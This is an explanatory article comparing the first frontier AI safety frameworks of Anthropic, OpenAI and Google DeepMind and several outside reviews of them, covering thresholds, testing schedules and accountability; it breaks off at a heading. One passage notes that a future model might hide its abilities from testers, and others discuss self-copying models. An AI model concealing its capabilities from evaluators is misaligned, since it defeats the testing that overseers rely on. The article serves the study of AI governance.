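# Comparative reviews and ratings of the first frontier AI safety frameworks

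## The three frameworks and who reviewed them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out, ahead of time, how it will test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the aim is to keep the risks of building and releasing such models at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies acted voluntarily, and each chose its own terms and rules. Outside groups soon began to compare the frameworks.

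A company training a new language model might worry that it could help people make biological weapons. The company has already defined a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For example, the threshold might be the ability to help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology make a known pathogen. Partway through training, staff test the model against a slightly lower warning level, so that they have some notice before it reaches the threshold. If the model reaches the warning level, the company must put mitigations (measures that lower risk) in place. It must protect the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) well enough that a criminal group could not steal them, and it needs filters and monitoring that keep customers from getting the dangerous help. The company stops training if the security is not ready, and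 does not release the model if the filters are not ready.

That story includes most of the issues the reviewers argued about: who picks the threshold, how often the tests run, how good the safeguards have to be, and whether the company can persuade itself not to stop.

### The first versions

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect on 19 September 2023. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covers models that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic rated Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it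 would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It also reaches ASL-3 if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and run on its own, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate across a list of test tasks. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

The testing schedule is based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real threshold. A model that narrowly avoids triggering one test is still about sixfold short of the threshold, and its effective compute grows at most fourfold before the next test. The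 next test should therefore catch it at least a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

If a test indicates that a model may be close to the next level and that level's security measures are not in place, Anthropic must pause training and study the model. If staff conclude that the test was too cautious, they write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model has already passed the next level, the company locks down the weights and considers deleting them. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening these restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

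OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, grades models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. For example, a model that meaningfully helps existing experts create a known biological threat rates medium, and one that enables anyone with basic training to create one rates high. OpenAI grades every model with and without its safety measures, which can include limiting access to trusted users. The company may release a model only if its grade with the measures in place is medium or below, and may develop it further only if that grade is high or below. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse it.

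The "beta" label on OpenAI's framework is accurate. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative, and the sample scorecard has the letter X where the test results would go.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained how the company defines its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Researchers identify the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then determine the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in that harm. Google DeepMind (2024) listed seven CCLs across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model reaches one of them if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading AI lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The company also set out separate tiers of security measures and deployment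 safeguards, but it had not yet decided which tiers to apply at each CCL.

Google DeepMind's framework has a looser rule for stopping than the other two. If a model triggered the early warning tests before the mitigations were ready, the company would either put further deployment or development on hold or use "additional protocols", such as more precise tests, to ensure that no model reached a CCL without the mitigations in place. The company called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025, so reviewers in 2024 were assessing a plan that was not yet in operation.

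### Why the three do not line up

ASL-3, "high" and a CCL differ in scope. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* that OpenAI's grades and Google DeepMind's levels each concern one capability at a time, while an ASL applies more broadly. Under the RSP, a model that is dangerous only in biology becomes an ASL-3 model and must meet every ASL-3 requirement.

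The frameworks also place the same ability at different risk levels. One example is a model that could acquire money and computers and keep copies of itself running in the outside world. Anthropic initially guessed that this ability belonged at ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined. OpenAI rated it critical, a grade at which even further development has to stop unless safeguards lower the grade. Google DeepMind made it the only autonomy level in its framework and had not yet attached particular safeguards to it. A reviewer comparing how strict the companies are about self-replicating models has to decide whether to reward the early definition, the severe consequence or the clear description.

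OpenAI said it would test as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled; Anthropic's interval was fourfold and Google DeepMind's sixfold. These intervals don't show which company was most careful, because an interval means little without the size of the safety buffer, and OpenAI gave no figure for one. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, summarised Google DeepMind's buffer in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* as at least sixfold. That is the same as the interval between tests, so it guarantees no extra margin. Anthropic's buffer is larger than its interval by a factor of 1.5, which leaves a little room on paper, but it is unclear whether anybody can measure effective compute, or the distance to a threshold, well enough for that to mean much.

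### The Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind launched its framework shortly before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* noted that the company would discuss the framework there the following week. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks from its models. Four more companies have joined since.

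This changed the purpose of comparing frameworks. Until then, comparing Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's meant studying two companies' experiments. After Seoul, more than a dozen other companies had promised to publish the same kind of document, and they needed to know what one normally contains, with only three examples to copy from. Everyone else needed a way to tell whether a framework was serious, because a company could keep its promise to publish one while committing itself to very little.

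METR keeps an index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and says it hopes for "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". Twelve companies have published frameworks. When METR last updated the page, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing despite their promise. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

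### The reviews

Reviewers began comparing companies' safety policies before the Seoul summit. In October 2023, just before an earlier summit in Britain, the UK government issued guidance on good safety practice. A team led from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored six companies' policies against it. Only one of the three frameworks, Anthropic's, existed then.

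Jack Titus then wrote a critique, *Can Preparedness Frameworks Pull Their Weight?*, for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz each critiqued Google DeepMind's framework soon after it appeared. In August 2024, METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which set out what the three frameworks share. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, then proposed a rubric, a set of criteria that others could use to grade a framework. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its own ratings. At the end of the year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, gave letter grades to whole companies, with the framework as one piece of evidence among many.

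The table lists the first edition of each review. "Ranked" means the reviewer published scores or grades that put the companies in order. A reviewer can prefer one framework to another without ranking them.

| Date | Review | Versions read | Output | Ranked the companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Leverhulme Centre | RSP 1.0, with other companies' policies of the time | Rating | Yes |
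| First half of 2024 | Titus, Federation of American Scientists | RSP 1.0; Preparedness Framework beta | Critique | No |
| May 2024 | Stein-Perlman | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Critique | No |
| June 2024 | Mowshowitz | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Critique | No |
| August 2024 | METR | All three first versions | List | No |
| September 2024 | GovAI | None graded | Rubric | No |
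| October 2024 | SaferAI | All three first versions | Rating | Yes |
| December 2024 | Future of Life Institute | RSP 2.0; first versions of the other two | Rating | Yes |

### Which text a verdict is about

The version column matters because a framework can change soon after it is rated. SaferAI published its first ratings at the start of October 2024. On 15 October, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced the text that SaferAI had read, so anyone who looked up Anthropic's rating that November found a score for a policy no longer in force.

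*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog, compares the escape clause across versions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards only in the extreme emergency described above. Version 2.0 widened the exception a good deal, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. A reviewer who gave Anthropic credit for a firm stopping rule in September 2024 might have given it less by November.

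OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also rewritten their frameworks, sometimes in different directions. Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four categories in 2023. For version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, METR lists only biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind was adding a level for harmful manipulation. A 2024 assessment of how well either company covered persuasion would therefore be out of date.

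As of late 2026, Anthropic applies its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and Google DeepMind applies version 3.1 of its framework, which it adopted in April. The latest edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the one introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, an assessment of its newest model.

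The biggest change from the 2024 texts came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. The policy keeps the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund were less troubled by this than some other observers, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The 2024 reviewers assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that still included the commitment, and all three companies have since replaced the texts they reviewed.

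## Scoring company policies against UK government guidance

The first people to score AI companies' safety policies could take their criteria from a list the British government had just published. In September 2023 the Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before a summit at the start of November. The government announced the replies on 27 October in a press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day it published the list, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), as a guide for people reading the policies.

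The guide lists 42 practices in nine categories. Red teaming, in the second row below, means testing a model by acting as an attacker.

| Category | Practices | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Prepare to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Let independent outsiders test models |
| Reporting and information sharing | 3 | Share details of a model before and during training |
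| Security controls | 8 | Guard against malicious insiders |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore watermarks |
| Research on AI risks | 4 | Conduct research to advance AI safety |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | Prepare to withdraw a model quickly |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Audit training data before using it |

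The first category covers the same ground as a frontier safety framework. The guide gives more detailed recommendations for each practice, and some are demanding. For example, a threshold should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it.

Two groups of reviewers treated the government's list as a standard, although the government had not presented it as one. The government called the document a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, declined to recommend any particular combination of practices, and warned that some practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. Some companies were already following some of the practices, and the companies saw the document before the government published it.

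### The Leverhulme Centre's scores

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published their scores in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* on 31 October, four days after the guide came out. The review covered six of the seven companies whose replies the UK government lists. It left out Inflection, which was building a personal AI assistant.

Fifteen people took part, including academics, forecasters and specialists in AI regulation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who later criticised Google DeepMind's framework, was a co-author. A company earned two points for each practice that its policy met, one for each that it "maybe" met and none for each that it failed, so the maximum was 84. The reviewers then converted each score to a percentage and a letter grade. An A required 90%, each lower letter covered the next ten percentage points, and anything under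 50% was an F.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 (approximate) | Letter | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Data controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting and information sharing |
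| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security; misuse |

Only about one point separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Moving OpenAI from "maybe meets" to "meets" on a single practice would have tied it for second place, and moving it from "fails" to "meets" would have put it second on its own. At least two people assigned and checked each score, so a score may reflect far fewer than fifteen opinions, and the article does not report how often the scorers disagreed. The order of these three companies therefore means very little. Amazon's gap of 13 points or more is much harder to attribute to chance.

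The percentages are also easy to misread because they include partial credit. Anthropic earned 82% of the points, or 69. It could have met 34 practices, maybe met one and failed seven, or it could have met 27 and maybe met the other 15. It therefore clearly met somewhere between 64% and 81% of the practices.

Only Anthropic had published a framework by then. Google DeepMind told the government that it was still preparing its policy, OpenAI had not released its own, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. All three lost most of their points for this reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI's policy would set thresholds in advance, attach mitigations to them or prepare the company for a pause. OpenAI published its framework seven weeks later, with thresholds and rules for stopping. The scores in this category mostly reflect who had published by late October,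 so readers can't use them to judge whose framework was better.

Having a framework also counted for less than one might expect, because capability scaling was worth only 14 of the 84 points. A company that scored zero there and full marks everywhere else would have finished on 83%, just ahead of Anthropic. Vulnerability reporting and identifiers of AI-generated material were together worth 12 points. Every practice counted equally, so a subject's weight depended on how many practices the government had divided it into.

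Anthropic lost points mainly because it seems to have taken the questions about data to mean its users' data, when the government was asking about training data in general. That category was worth eight points, nearly a tenth of the total. Because Anthropic answered a different question, the reviewers could not judge how well it audited its training data, or whether it did so at all.

### Coverage and quality

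A checklist of this kind is good at finding gaps. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that none of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a serious case of misuse. Companies can act on findings like these, and readers can check them against the policies.

The scorers still had to use judgment. Anthropic had promised to document and test its safety procedures, including its ability to restrict access to a future ASL-3 model in an emergency. Because the promise concerned models that did not exist yet, scorers could rate it "maybe meets" or a failure, depending on how strict they were.

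A checklist reveals much less about whether a practice works. All six companies met "conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the practice was too vague. A company could meet it with a large, productive research team or a small, aimless one. The same problem affects practices that sound more concrete. A policy can show that a company has an address for reporting vulnerabilities, but someone would have to send a report to find out whether anyone reads them.

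Nate Soares and Matthew Gray made a similar complaint in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that focuses on the danger of AI smarter than people. Gray noticed that one company paid up to $15,000 for a reported bug and another up to $20,000, and wondered whether the difference mattered. Gray thought a meaningful assessment would also have to look at the companies' track records and other statements.

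Soares and Gray ranked the companies differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Soares put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, while Gray thought the two about equal. Both put Google DeepMind well behind them, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored it a point ahead of OpenAI. All of them placed Amazon fifth and Meta last. The disagreement about OpenAI makes sense given their criteria. Soares and Gray gave credit for taking the danger of highly advanced AI seriously, which OpenAI had written about at length, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave credit for covering the government's list.

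Soares also thought that none of the policies came close to adequate. A score against a checklist can't support or refute that opinion, because a company can cover every item on a list that leaves out something essential. Soares thought the missing item was an independent assessment of how much risk each company was imposing.

The 2023 scores partly measured whether a company had published a framework. All six companies are now on METR's list of those that have, so this no longer distinguishes them.

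### A closer reading of Anthropic's policy

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, tried to overcome these limits by narrowing the scope of its review. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) assessed only version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP, and only against the guide's category on capability scaling. They counted 27 detailed recommendations in that category and aimed to identify the most important.

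Four researchers independently chose six recommendations each. They counted a recommendation as essential if any company safety policy without it would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. They then compared their choices, discussed disagreements and kept the eight recommendations that at least two of them considered essential. Two of the eight concerned thresholds, and the researchers assessed those together, which left seven topics.

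This sets priorities more thoughtfully than counting every practice equally. But the threshold was fairly low, since a recommendation could remain even if half the group thought a policy could do without it.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues gave no scores. They described their approach as more qualitative than the Leverhulme review and said they wanted to draw lessons for other companies, not to single out Anthropic for criticism. A written assessment suited their review because it covered only one company, leaving no others to rank. It could also describe a partly followed practice more usefully than a "maybe" could. For example, they explained that Anthropic planned external audits but would not start them until ASL-4, and recommended starting at ASL-3.

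The researchers liked two parts of the policy most and wanted other companies to copy them. Anthropic had tied its mitigations to results, so following a safety procedure would not be enough if the danger remained. It had also promised to plan for a pause in training, including by managing its finances so that it could afford one.

The researchers liked Anthropic's combination of forecasts and tests but warned that tests can miss what a model is able to do. They cited an experiment in which offering a language model a $300,000 tip improved its answers. A tester who doesn't know the right trick will underestimate the model, and a future model might have an incentive to hide its abilities. The researchers thought the monitoring during training was decent. The only post-release monitoring they saw was automated detection of harmful use, and they suggested adding staff to watch for incidents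 around the clock.

Aside from its criticism of the thresholds, the report's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic should alert the authorities when a model crossed a set level of risk, perhaps ASL-3 or ASL-4. According to the report, the RSP mentioned sharing information with governments only in its clause on extreme emergencies. That is slightly unfair, because Anthropic had also promised to work with law enforcement or national security authorities on the most serious attempts at misuse. But the criticism holds, because that promise was about dangerous customers, and Anthropic had not committed to telling a government if its own tests found a dangerous model.

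Anthropic has since moved toward the outside scrutiny the researchers wanted. Its current policy has a section on external review of its risk reports.

### How much risk is too much?

The report's most original argument is that Anthropic's thresholds were too lax. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model might reach ASL-4 once AI became the "primary source of national security risk in a major area", such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They asked how large that risk would be, and whether other industries would accept it.

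Regulators elsewhere often set limits on societal risk, the risk that a single event kills many people. The report took these limits from *General Knowledge – Paper Study on Risk Tolerance* (Rose, Flamberg and colleagues, 2016), a survey of industrial practice presented to a working group on pipeline safety in the United States. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year, set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1991, to 1 in 10 billion a year in the Czech Republic. Many regulators also define a "broadly acceptable" level, usually a hundred times lower than their maximum.

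The baseline is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's (2017) estimate, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, that the chance of a biological attack on that scale is around 1 in 100 a year without any help from AI. If the risk from AI has to match this baseline before a model counts as ASL-4, AI can add almost another 1 in 100 a year before that threshold is reached. That added risk is about 100 times the most lenient industrial limit and 100 million times the strictest.

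Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively proposed setting the ASL-4 threshold within the range of industrial maximums, and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. A company that chose the most lenient option would treat a model as ASL-4 at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and as ASL-3 at 1 in a million a year.

They also objected to defining the threshold relative to a baseline at all. If advances in biotechnology raised the ordinary risk of biological attack to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before the stricter safeguards applied. If the ordinary risk fell, a model could become ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous. A less scrupulous company could also pick whichever estimate of the baseline suited it.

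Anthropic had chosen a relative definition deliberately, explaining in a footnote that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became widely available. That is reasonable, since a model adds little danger by revealing information that is already widely known. Anthropic also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so that one reckless company could not lower the standard for the rest. It did not address how to choose among estimates.

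Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 cases in which states used or may have used biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, about one every five years. They halved that rate because many of the cases happened during wars between great powers, which are infrequent. They then assumed a rate of 1% a year for attacks that kill thousands or tens of thousands of people. They called the true rate "highly uncertain", and their evidence for attacks that large was thin. It included one Japanese attack in China, which led to an estimated 30,000 deaths, and an epidemic of more than 17,000 cases that is only alleged to have been deliberate.

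However, the baseline would have to be a hundred times too high before an equal risk from AI fell within even the most lenient limit. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's separate model of terrorism provides a rough check. In that model, an attack that kills 1,000 people is about 30 times less likely than one that kills a single person. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite from 1972 to 2014 killed anybody. At a rate of one deadly attack in 42 years, the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is about 1 in 1,300 a year. That is nearly eight times the British limit, even though it excludes war.

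The mismatch in scale is more damaging, because the baseline covers the whole world while the industrial limits apply to particular sites. Rose and colleagues warned that a limit has to fit the scale of what is being assessed, whether one facility or many. The 1991 British figure came from a study of Canvey Island, a cluster of hazardous plants, and in 2008 the regulator made its limit for several facilities ten times looser than its limit for one. A hundred separate sites, each at 1 in 10,000 a year, would together cause a disaster about once a century, the same rate as the biological baseline. So the comparison does not show that society would refuse a risk of 1 in 100 a year from a whole industry, and it is not obvious whether a model used worldwide is more like one plant or a hundred.

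The comparison is also between risk before safeguards and risk after them. The Canvey Island figures accounted for the plants' safety measures, whereas Anderson-Samways and colleagues applied their proposed limits to a model without its safeguards. But an ASL threshold is the point at which stronger protections begin, and a model approaching ASL-4 would already have the ASL-3 protections. "Equal to baseline" is too lax only if a model just short of ASL-4 would still pose too much risk with those protections in place, and nobody estimated that remaining risk. Anthropic had also suggested a test for ASL-4 that does not depend on a baseline, which was whether releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths, but the report omitted it.

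The complaint about vagueness is stronger than the calculation. Two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model "substantially" increased the risk of catastrophe, and the government's guide had recommended thresholds that would prevent such disagreement. In fairness to Anthropic, the UK government's own example, a model that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud", is no clearer. The guide also accepted qualitative criteria, so the researchers were holding Anthropic to a higher standard than the government had set.

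It is unclear whether a company could use a numerical limit, because nobody knows how to measure whether a language model adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in a million. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty, suggested using qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers, and thought that a government or industry body should eventually set both. SaferAI later made a stated risk tolerance one of its rating criteria. Companies in older industries do not always have one either. Rose and colleagues surveyed about a hundred pipeline operators, and only nine of the 24 that replied had defined a level of risk they would not tolerate. One obstacle was a lack of historical data, and AI companies have far less of it than pipeline operators do.

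## METR's comparison of common elements

In August 2024, with all three frameworks published, METR compared them and listed what they had in common, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues judged companies against a list that a government had written. The first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is 22 pages long, consists mostly of quotations, and has no scores or ranking.

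### Eight elements

For each element, METR wrote a short definition, gave background on why the element matters, and quoted passages from the frameworks with page numbers. The background on deployment mitigations, for example, includes a warning that these mitigations work only while the company keeps possession of the model weights.

| Element | What it means | How METR's definition begins |
|---|---|---|
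| Covered threat models | The dangers a company tests for, and the level of ability at which each one calls for new mitigations | "Thresholds" |
| Model weight security | How well the company must protect the weights from theft as its models become more dangerous | "Outlines" |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures that keep users from getting dangerous help, such as training the model to refuse | "Outlines" |
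| Conditions for halting | When the company will stop releasing or developing a model because the mitigations are not ready | "Commitments" |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing hard enough to find out what a model can really do, for example with its refusals removed | "Intentions" |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When the tests happen: before release, during training and afterwards | "Requirements" |
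| Accountability | Checks on whether the company follows its own policy, such as outside audits | "Exploratory intentions" |
| Updating | How the company revises the policy as it learns more | "Intentions" |

The wording in the last column varies in strength, from requirements (the firmest) to intentions to exploratory intentions. METR did not grade the companies, but this wording is the closest thing to an assessment in the document. Each term has to describe all three companies at once.

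The quotations make METR's summaries easy to check, but they also reveal some gaps. METR discusses four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and models that automate AI research. It quotes all three companies on biological weapons and self-copying, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the other two. Anthropic had named cyber threats as a kind of misuse, but was still planning to work with experts on how to test for them.

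Even where all three companies cover an element, their passages can be hard to compare. For example, readers can't tell from the passages on weight security whose weights would be hardest to steal. Anthropic described an outcome in which criminals would be unlikely to be able to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model and a state could do so only at significant expense. Google DeepMind described five levels of protection, from ordinary industry controls to special hardware and weights that staff generally cannot access. OpenAI listed steps that tighter security "might" require.

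A comparison like METR's can show that the frameworks share a structure. All three companies describe dangerous abilities, plan to test for them, tie safeguards to the results and address what happens if the safeguards are not ready. That was useful to the other companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

METR's comparison cannot show that the commitments are strong or sufficient. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have the element "covered threat models", and both set a threshold for helping amateurs create known biological threats, but only OpenAI had said what would happen once a model crossed it.

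### METR's part in the idea

METR was comparing descendants of its own proposal. In September 2023 it was still part of the Alignment Research Center and used the name ARC Evals. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the organisation set out five components of a good policy:

- **Limits:** which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue?
- **Protections:** what safeguards does the company need?
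- **Evaluation:** how will it catch early warning signs?
- **Response:** is it prepared to pause?
- **Accountability:** can outsiders verify that it is keeping its commitments, and how does it change the policy?

The eight elements of 2024 are largely the same as those in the earlier list, but divided more finely. In the earlier list, protections cover both weight security and deployment mitigations, evaluation covers both elicitation and timing, and accountability also covers updating.

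METR helped Anthropic with its policy, which took effect a week before METR published its five components. Anthropic thanked METR for "substantial advice and collaboration" and wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of the framework that METR and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing. When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach. METR has also worked with all three companies on pilot risk assessments.

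The presence of METR's elements in Anthropic's policy is therefore poor evidence that they are the right ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks after METR's list and Anthropic's policy were both public. They may have reached the same structure independently or borrowed it, and the quotations can't show which.

In 2023 METR had hoped that third parties would "compare", "critique and stress-test" the companies' policies. Its own 2024 document compares them but does not critique them. It also sets a lower standard than the 2023 page. METR originally wanted key stakeholders to be able to verify that a company was carrying out its policy, but in the 2024 accountability element it asked only for "exploratory intentions". The lower standard makes sense in a description, which has to fit the weakest of the three texts. But anyone who treats the common elements as the requirements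 for a good framework will adopt a lower standard than METR first proposed.

METR states on its index of company policies that listing the documents "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance". In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, METR similarly calls the report descriptive and says it does not represent METR's recommendations.

Still, a description of common elements can become a template for new frameworks. METR (2025) published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on a European code of practice and secondarily on *Common Elements*. METR again cautioned that the example was not necessarily its idea of a good framework. Even so, a company that starts from the example will probably include the common elements, which will make them more common.

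### How often to test

METR wrote that all three frameworks "require" evaluations whenever effective compute has increased significantly, and also at regular intervals, but the passages below that sentence are less uniform.

| Company | Wording | Growth in effective compute | Calendar interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "will conduct" | Every 4x | Every three months |
| OpenAI | "will be running" | Over 2x | None; "continually" |
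| Google DeepMind | "are aiming to" | Every 6x | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |

METR's sentence describes Anthropic accurately. It fits OpenAI only in part, because in the passage METR quotes, OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" rather than at regular intervals. This could be the most demanding schedule of the three, but it is also the hardest to check, because only someone inside OpenAI would know whether it had tested as often as needed, whereas an outsider can tell whether a company has missed a three-month deadline.

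The word "require" is too strong for Google DeepMind. The company only aims to test every three months, so taking five would miss a target without breaking a rule. Its cautious wording was probably honest, since its framework was not yet in operation.

The growth interval affects how many rounds of testing a company runs over several generations of models. If its effective compute grew 64-fold in that time, testing at every doubling would take six rounds, at every fourfold increase three, and at every sixfold increase two.

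Even that calculation assumes the companies measure effective compute the same way, and they may not. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques, and planned to track it with measures such as the model's prediction error on a test set. Google DeepMind used scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and compute, and estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. The passage from OpenAI does not define the term. A fourfold increase by Anthropic's measure might therefore not be fourfold by Google DeepMind's.

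All three companies planned to test more as effective compute grew. Anthropic committed to a testing schedule, Google DeepMind hoped to keep to one, and OpenAI left the timing to its own judgment.

METR repeated its original sentence in the November 2024 edition, although Anthropic had by then lengthened its interval from three months to six. METR dropped the sentence from the December 2025 edition. By then it had no growth multiple or calendar interval to quote from either OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's newer framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release externally, among other cases. Google DeepMind assesses a new model for its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities. METR still counts both companies as having this element, which it now defines as "concrete timelines".

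Tying a test to a release is concrete enough, and may be more practical than tying it to a disputed measure of compute. But it does less to address dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights during training. The old schedules covered that period explicitly, while the new passages cover parts of it. OpenAI will choose a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, and Google DeepMind may run tests at the end of a training stage.

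### Who checks the company

The phrase "exploratory intentions" fairly describes Google DeepMind's position on accountability in 2024. The company was "exploring" policies on alerting outside bodies when a model reached a warning level, and it planned to "explore" how to involve independent third parties.

OpenAI wrote, much more firmly, that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and mitigations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. METR made this plan sound weaker than it was, though it had made Google DeepMind's plans on timing sound firmer than they were.

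OpenAI's promise had a large gap because it included no minimum frequency for audits. The company's own Safety Advisory Group would decide how often they happened, and OpenAI's leadership or board could also request one. OpenAI could therefore have gone a long time without an audit and still complied with the text.

In the passage METR quotes, Anthropic writes that external audits "should" support verification of its safety measures at ASL-4, two levels above its model at the time. On wording alone, OpenAI made the strongest commitment and Google DeepMind the weakest. None of the three companies' passages guaranteed an external check in the following year.

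The order soon changed. In version 2.0 of its policy, as METR shows in the November 2024 edition, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The review would cover whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, which is close to what Anderson-Samways and colleagues had asked for.

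OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The passages METR quotes from the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework no longer include the audits. OpenAI now says it will have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities "when available and feasible", if it decides the release warrants it. METR's later tables list OpenAI as having the accountability element both before and after this change.

In November 2024 METR also broadened the element to include internal governance, such as Anthropic's appointment of a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's plan for safety drills. By 2025 METR's definition required "both internal and external" oversight, but METR did not apply it strictly. For Naver, a South Korean internet company, it quotes only a passage about an internal centre, a working group and the board, none of which is external oversight.

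### When to stop

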